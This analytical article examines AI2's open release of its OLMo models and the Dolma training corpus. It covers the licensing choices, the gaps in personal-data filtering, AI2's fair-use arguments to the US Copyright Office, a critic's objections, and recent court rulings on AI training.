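| Safety | 84.2 | 89.5 | 85.8 |

A model that programs this much better is more useful to almost everyone, including people who write malicious software. The higher safety score is welcome, but it applies only to the tuned model as AI2 released it. AI2 warns on the same page that users can easily prompt its models to produce harmful content. AI2 also publishes the earlier stages, so anyone can start from a version with no safety training.

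The point about comparable models has held up better. Qwen's model was also available under Apache 2.0, and it beat Olmo 3.1 on 14 of the 17 measures AI2 reported. Someone looking for the most capable free model to misuse would have had little reason to choose Olmo. Ettinger and colleagues do call their best model the strongest *fully open* reasoning model at its release, so no equally strong rival came with the same data and checkpoints. Those extras are mostly useful to researchers, though they might also help someone find out how a safeguard worked and undo it.

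The case for Apache 2.0 therefore still seems reasonable for Olmo 3, but it now depends heavily on what other developers have released, so AI2 would have to reassess it for each stronger model, perhaps soon. AI2's news list for August to November 2026 includes no new flagship Olmo model, but in October the institute released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. If AI2 used this software to build a model stronger than any other with public weights, it could no longer say that comparable models were already available.

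## Publishing the training data: copyright, privacy and liability

AI2 created OLMo's weights, but other people wrote almost all the text in Dolma, the model's training dataset. Any developer who trains on such text takes a legal risk, and AI2 increased its risk by also publishing the text.

### What publication adds to the risk

US copyright law treats copying a work and distributing copies as separate rights, so a court could accept AI2's training as fair use and still rule against the publication of Dolma.

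Publication also gives authors evidence. Dolma identifies each web document by its original address, so a newspaper can look for its own articles, whereas it might need a court order to see data that a developer keeps secret. Atkinson notes that releasing a training set should make infringement easier to prove. Yet of the defendants in the more than forty lawsuits he had counted against generative AI companies, only Meta claimed to be open source, and he was unsure why. One likely reason is that authors can recover more money from a large company than from a nonprofit.

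### What ODC-BY licenses

AI2 moved Dolma from an ImpACT licence to ODC-BY in April 2024, but neither licence could give permission on behalf of the original authors. Under its terms, ODC-BY covers AI2's rights in the database and "not the contents of the Database individually".

While the ImpACT licence still applied, the Hugging Face user hac541309 asked in *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc* whether AI2 could redistribute Wikipedia under it, since Wikipedia's own licences require people who share adapted versions to keep the same terms. The user also cited a notice from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, that work on a public-domain book creates no new copyright in it.

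AI2 could not relicense either source. Wikipedia's licence forbids distributors to add restrictions, so AI2's ban on re-hosting could not properly apply to the articles. Nobody holds US copyright in the Gutenberg books, so AI2 had no US copyright to license. ODC-BY removes most of this conflict by leaving each text under its original terms, but users have to find out what those terms are. The table combines the sizes and terms that Soldaini and colleagues give for each source.

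| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share | Terms of the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, from Common Crawl | 2,479 | 81% | Different for every site; often no licence |
| Code, from GitHub | 411 | 13% | Permissive software licences |
| Reddit posts | 89 | 3% | Reddit's terms as of March 2023 |
| Academic papers | 70 | 2% | Open access, in a collection under ODC-BY |
| Project Gutenberg books | 6 | 0.2% | No US copyright |
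| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4 | 0.1% | Creative Commons, with attribution and share-alike |

Even the licensed sources cause difficulties. Permissive software licences usually require anyone who passes on code to keep its copyright notice, but one of AI2's filters deleted copyright statements from the top of code files. Dolma records each file's name and repository, so a user can trace the licence, but a programmer could still object that AI2 distributed her code without the notice. Atkinson points to *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, in which the judge let programmers pursue contract claims for breaches of open-source licences, against which fair use is no defence.

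The Reddit posts came from Pushshift, a project that stopped distributing them after Reddit changed its terms. AI2 went on offering a filtered copy.

### The safeguards and their limits

Soldaini and colleagues consulted legal and ethics experts early in the project and considered their advice case by case. They do not name the experts. Dumas, Atkinson and Nam co-authored the paper, so AI2's own lawyers probably took part. However, Atkinson joined only in June 2023, after AI2 had downloaded most of the data.

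The clearest result of this caution was that Soldaini and colleagues left out Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta had used to train the first LLaMA model. Books3 was at the centre of lawsuits over AI, so they used about 56,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg instead.

This did not keep all pirated text out. Atkinson recounts that The Washington Post, working with AI2 researchers, found material from at least 28 pirate sites in C4, an older web collection. AI2 filtered C4 for poor writing, toxic language, duplicates and personal details before adding it to Dolma, but it did not filter for piracy, so some of that material probably remained.

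Soldaini and colleagues write that nobody can reliably detect copyrighted material in a corpus of this size. But almost every recent web page is copyrighted automatically, so a useful filter would have to detect permission rather than copyright, and many pages contain no statement about permission.

To find personal information, AI2 searched for character patterns typical of email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and phone numbers. It replaced the matches with placeholders on web pages that had five or fewer, and dropped pages that had more. According to the paper's main text, this masked details in 0.02% of documents and removed 0.001%. The data sheet in the same paper gives 0.05% and 0.11%, without explaining the difference.

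Whichever figures are right, the method missed a great deal. It did not search for names, home addresses or medical histories, and its pattern for phone numbers fits the North American format, so it would have missed many foreign numbers. More accurate software existed, but Soldaini and colleagues considered it impractical for so much text. Atkinson cites a study by AI2 and Hugging Face researchers in which filtering tools could reliably find only three of eight common kinds of personal data, the same three that AI2 chose. AI2 therefore did roughly what was feasible for a corpus it had decided to publish, but the people whose details remained in it had no say in that decision.

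They could ask for removal afterwards. The Dolma paper links to a request form in a footnote. Atkinson, who had worked at AI2, could not find the form on the dataset's page or through Google, so most people outside the field probably couldn't either.

### What Dumas and her colleagues told the Copyright Office

The response that Dumas signed in October 2023 gives AI2's full argument that training is presumptively fair use. Courts judge fair use by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market.

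AI2 relied mainly on two cases that the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, had brought against Google and HathiTrust, a digital library. The defendants had scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search them. A federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was fair use because search served a new purpose and did not replace the books. Google showed its users only short snippets.

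AI2 argued that training was similar to Google's book scanning. It said a model needs whole texts to learn general patterns, but during training "none of the original work is communicated to the public". This is a reasonable defence of private training, but it counts against publishing Dolma, since anyone who downloads the corpus gets the text itself. Google would have had a much weaker case if it had let people download the scanned books.

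AI2 also argued that developers discard most of what they collect and strip out the layout, so the result is no substitute for the original. It noted that OpenAI had kept just over 1% of the data it collected for GPT-3. But courts consider how much of *each work* a developer copied, and discarding other pages does not change how much of a remaining blog post was copied. A better point for AI2 is that hardly anyone would search through 11 terabytes of text to avoid paying for an article, so the harm to most authors' sales is probably small, which matters under the fourth factor.

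AI2 limited its argument to the use of training material before a release, so it did not defend the publication of Dolma. The dataset had come out ten weeks earlier, and the response describes it in detail.

For what models produce, AI2 proposed additional tests. Courts would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringing outputs, and whether the outputs were meant to compete with the copyright owner. Among other things, AI2 wanted these practices to count in a developer's favour:

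- obeying robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers what not to collect
- distributing training data only in a form that people cannot read
- releasing artifacts under a licence with enforceable limits on use

Dolma is plain text, so it would get no credit for the second. Within six months AI2 had also given up the third by choosing Apache 2.0 for OLMo and ODC-BY for Dolma. It had already conceded in the response that there was no agreed way to enforce such limits and that lawsuits would not do enough to deter misuse.

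AI2's case for transparency is stronger. It argued that outsiders need the data to audit models and develop better ways to remove personal information, and that policymakers otherwise depend on what companies choose to disclose. In one such audit, Soldaini and colleagues found six test datasets entirely contained in Dolma and excluded them when evaluating their models.

AI2 also rejected training only on "non-copyrighted" text. It cited a count of 228 billion tokens of such text, less than a tenth of Dolma, and predicted that a model trained on it would be weaker and possibly more biased. The label "non-copyrighted" is misleading, because most of that text is copyrighted but licensed for reuse. Only about 31 billion of the tokens are listed purely as public domain.

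### Atkinson's objections

Atkinson signed the same response. Two years later he wrote that courts should treat nearly all use of copyrighted works by generative AI companies as infringement. A lawyer's signature on an employer's submission is therefore weak evidence of the lawyer's own opinion, including in Dumas's case.

Atkinson argues that a developer's arguments for training on books without permission apply more strongly to a person who downloads and reads one without permission, because people learn more from less text and memorise less of it. If the developer's use is fair, the reader's must be too, which he considers absurd. The comparison is weaker on market harm, since a person who reads a pirated novel no longer needs to buy it, while a model trained on it does not necessarily replace a sale. But it works well against developers who use pirated books to avoid paying for them.

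AI2 justified distributing Dolma partly by saying that its sources were publicly available and that other developers already trained on them. Atkinson replies that people put work online to earn money or a reputation, not to give up their rights. He is right that putting work online does not give others permission to use it. AI2's point about availability is better understood as a claim that distributing Dolma did little additional harm, because anyone could already get the same web pages from Common Crawl.

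Atkinson calls a related practice "data laundering". A nonprofit collects text under rules that favour research, cleans it and publishes it, and companies then use it commercially. California's privacy law, for instance, does not apply to nonprofits. Atkinson also thinks the ODC-BY label misleads people into believing they may freely use the contents. The licence warns them otherwise, though he is probably right that few check.

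Atkinson's better example is DataComp-LM, a dataset of 240 trillion tokens from a group that included AI2 researchers. The group released it under a Creative Commons licence, although the web pages in it were not theirs to license. Atkinson accuses AI2 of training its "most prized models" on data it knew to be mislabelled in this way. AI2's general arguments for openness do not rebut that accusation.

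Once AI2 publishes a corpus, it can delete a person's details from its own copy but not from copies others have downloaded. Soldaini and colleagues wrote that they would sacrifice reproducibility in cases of significant harm to individuals, but that commitment can help people only before others download the data.

On safety, Atkinson mostly raises the familiar objections to open weights. Dirk Groeneveld, an AI2 engineer, had told TechCrunch that the benefits of openness outweighed the harms. But a corpus of already public text endangers privacy much more than public safety.

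Atkinson would still protect some research through a safe harbour with four conditions: the institution must be a nonprofit, mainly do scientific research, release artifacts only for non-commercial use under share-alike terms, and admit only verified researchers. Others could ask a democratic body for an exemption, and nobody would need one for data that was licensed or in the public domain. AI2 meets the first condition and arguably the second. Dolma fails the other two, since ODC-BY allows commercial use and anyone can download the corpus.

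These limits would hinder few academic scientists. But they would shut out journalists and authors who wanted to check the data, and Atkinson himself lists informing copyright holders and privacy advocates among the benefits of open datasets. AI2 could serve both groups by restricting downloads and offering a public search tool that showed short excerpts. This would also be much closer to what the court allowed Google to do.

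### Where the law stands

In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He also held that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, partly because each digital copy replaced the paper one and the company had not given copies to outsiders. AI2 cannot make that argument for Dolma, because it released the dataset to the public.

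In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He postponed ruling on a separate claim that Meta had distributed books by uploading parts of them while it downloaded others from a file-sharing network. Because AI2 publishes its training data, that claim is closer to its situation than anything the two judges decided.

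Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion in a settlement that won final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement sets no precedent, and it concerned how Anthropic obtained books, not the publication of a dataset, but at roughly $3,000 per book it shows how expensive copying can become. Most people whose writing is in Dolma could not expect similar payments, because US law generally reserves fixed damages for works registered with the Copyright Office in time, and few people register a web page. Book and newspaper publishers pose a greater legal risk.

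On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes the case as the first appellate fight over AI training and fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's holding that the headnotes were copyrightable and its treatment of fair use.

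The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to come up almost immediately in pending AI lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision does not bind courts in Washington State, where AI2 is based. ROSS was building a direct competitor to Westlaw and did not publish the headnotes. Neither this ruling nor the two in California decided whether a nonprofit may publish a whole corpus for research.

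The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but Atkinson notes that their developers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under that policy, developers must respect copyright owners' reservations of rights against automated copying. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, not to those who only publish a dataset. AI2 publishes both models and datasets. Publishing the full corpus reveals far more than a summary would, but it does not show that AI2 respected every reservation. The EU copyright exception for data mining covers copying and extraction, not making the copies available to the public.

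AI2 has kept publishing its data. It trained Olmo 3 on a selection from Dolma 3, a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens that includes web pages, code and scientific PDFs converted to plain text. AI2 documents how it built the collection and again licenses it under ODC-BY. The PDFs may carry more copyright risk than ordinary web pages, because publishers own the rights to many scientific papers and a paper in plain text is still useful to read.
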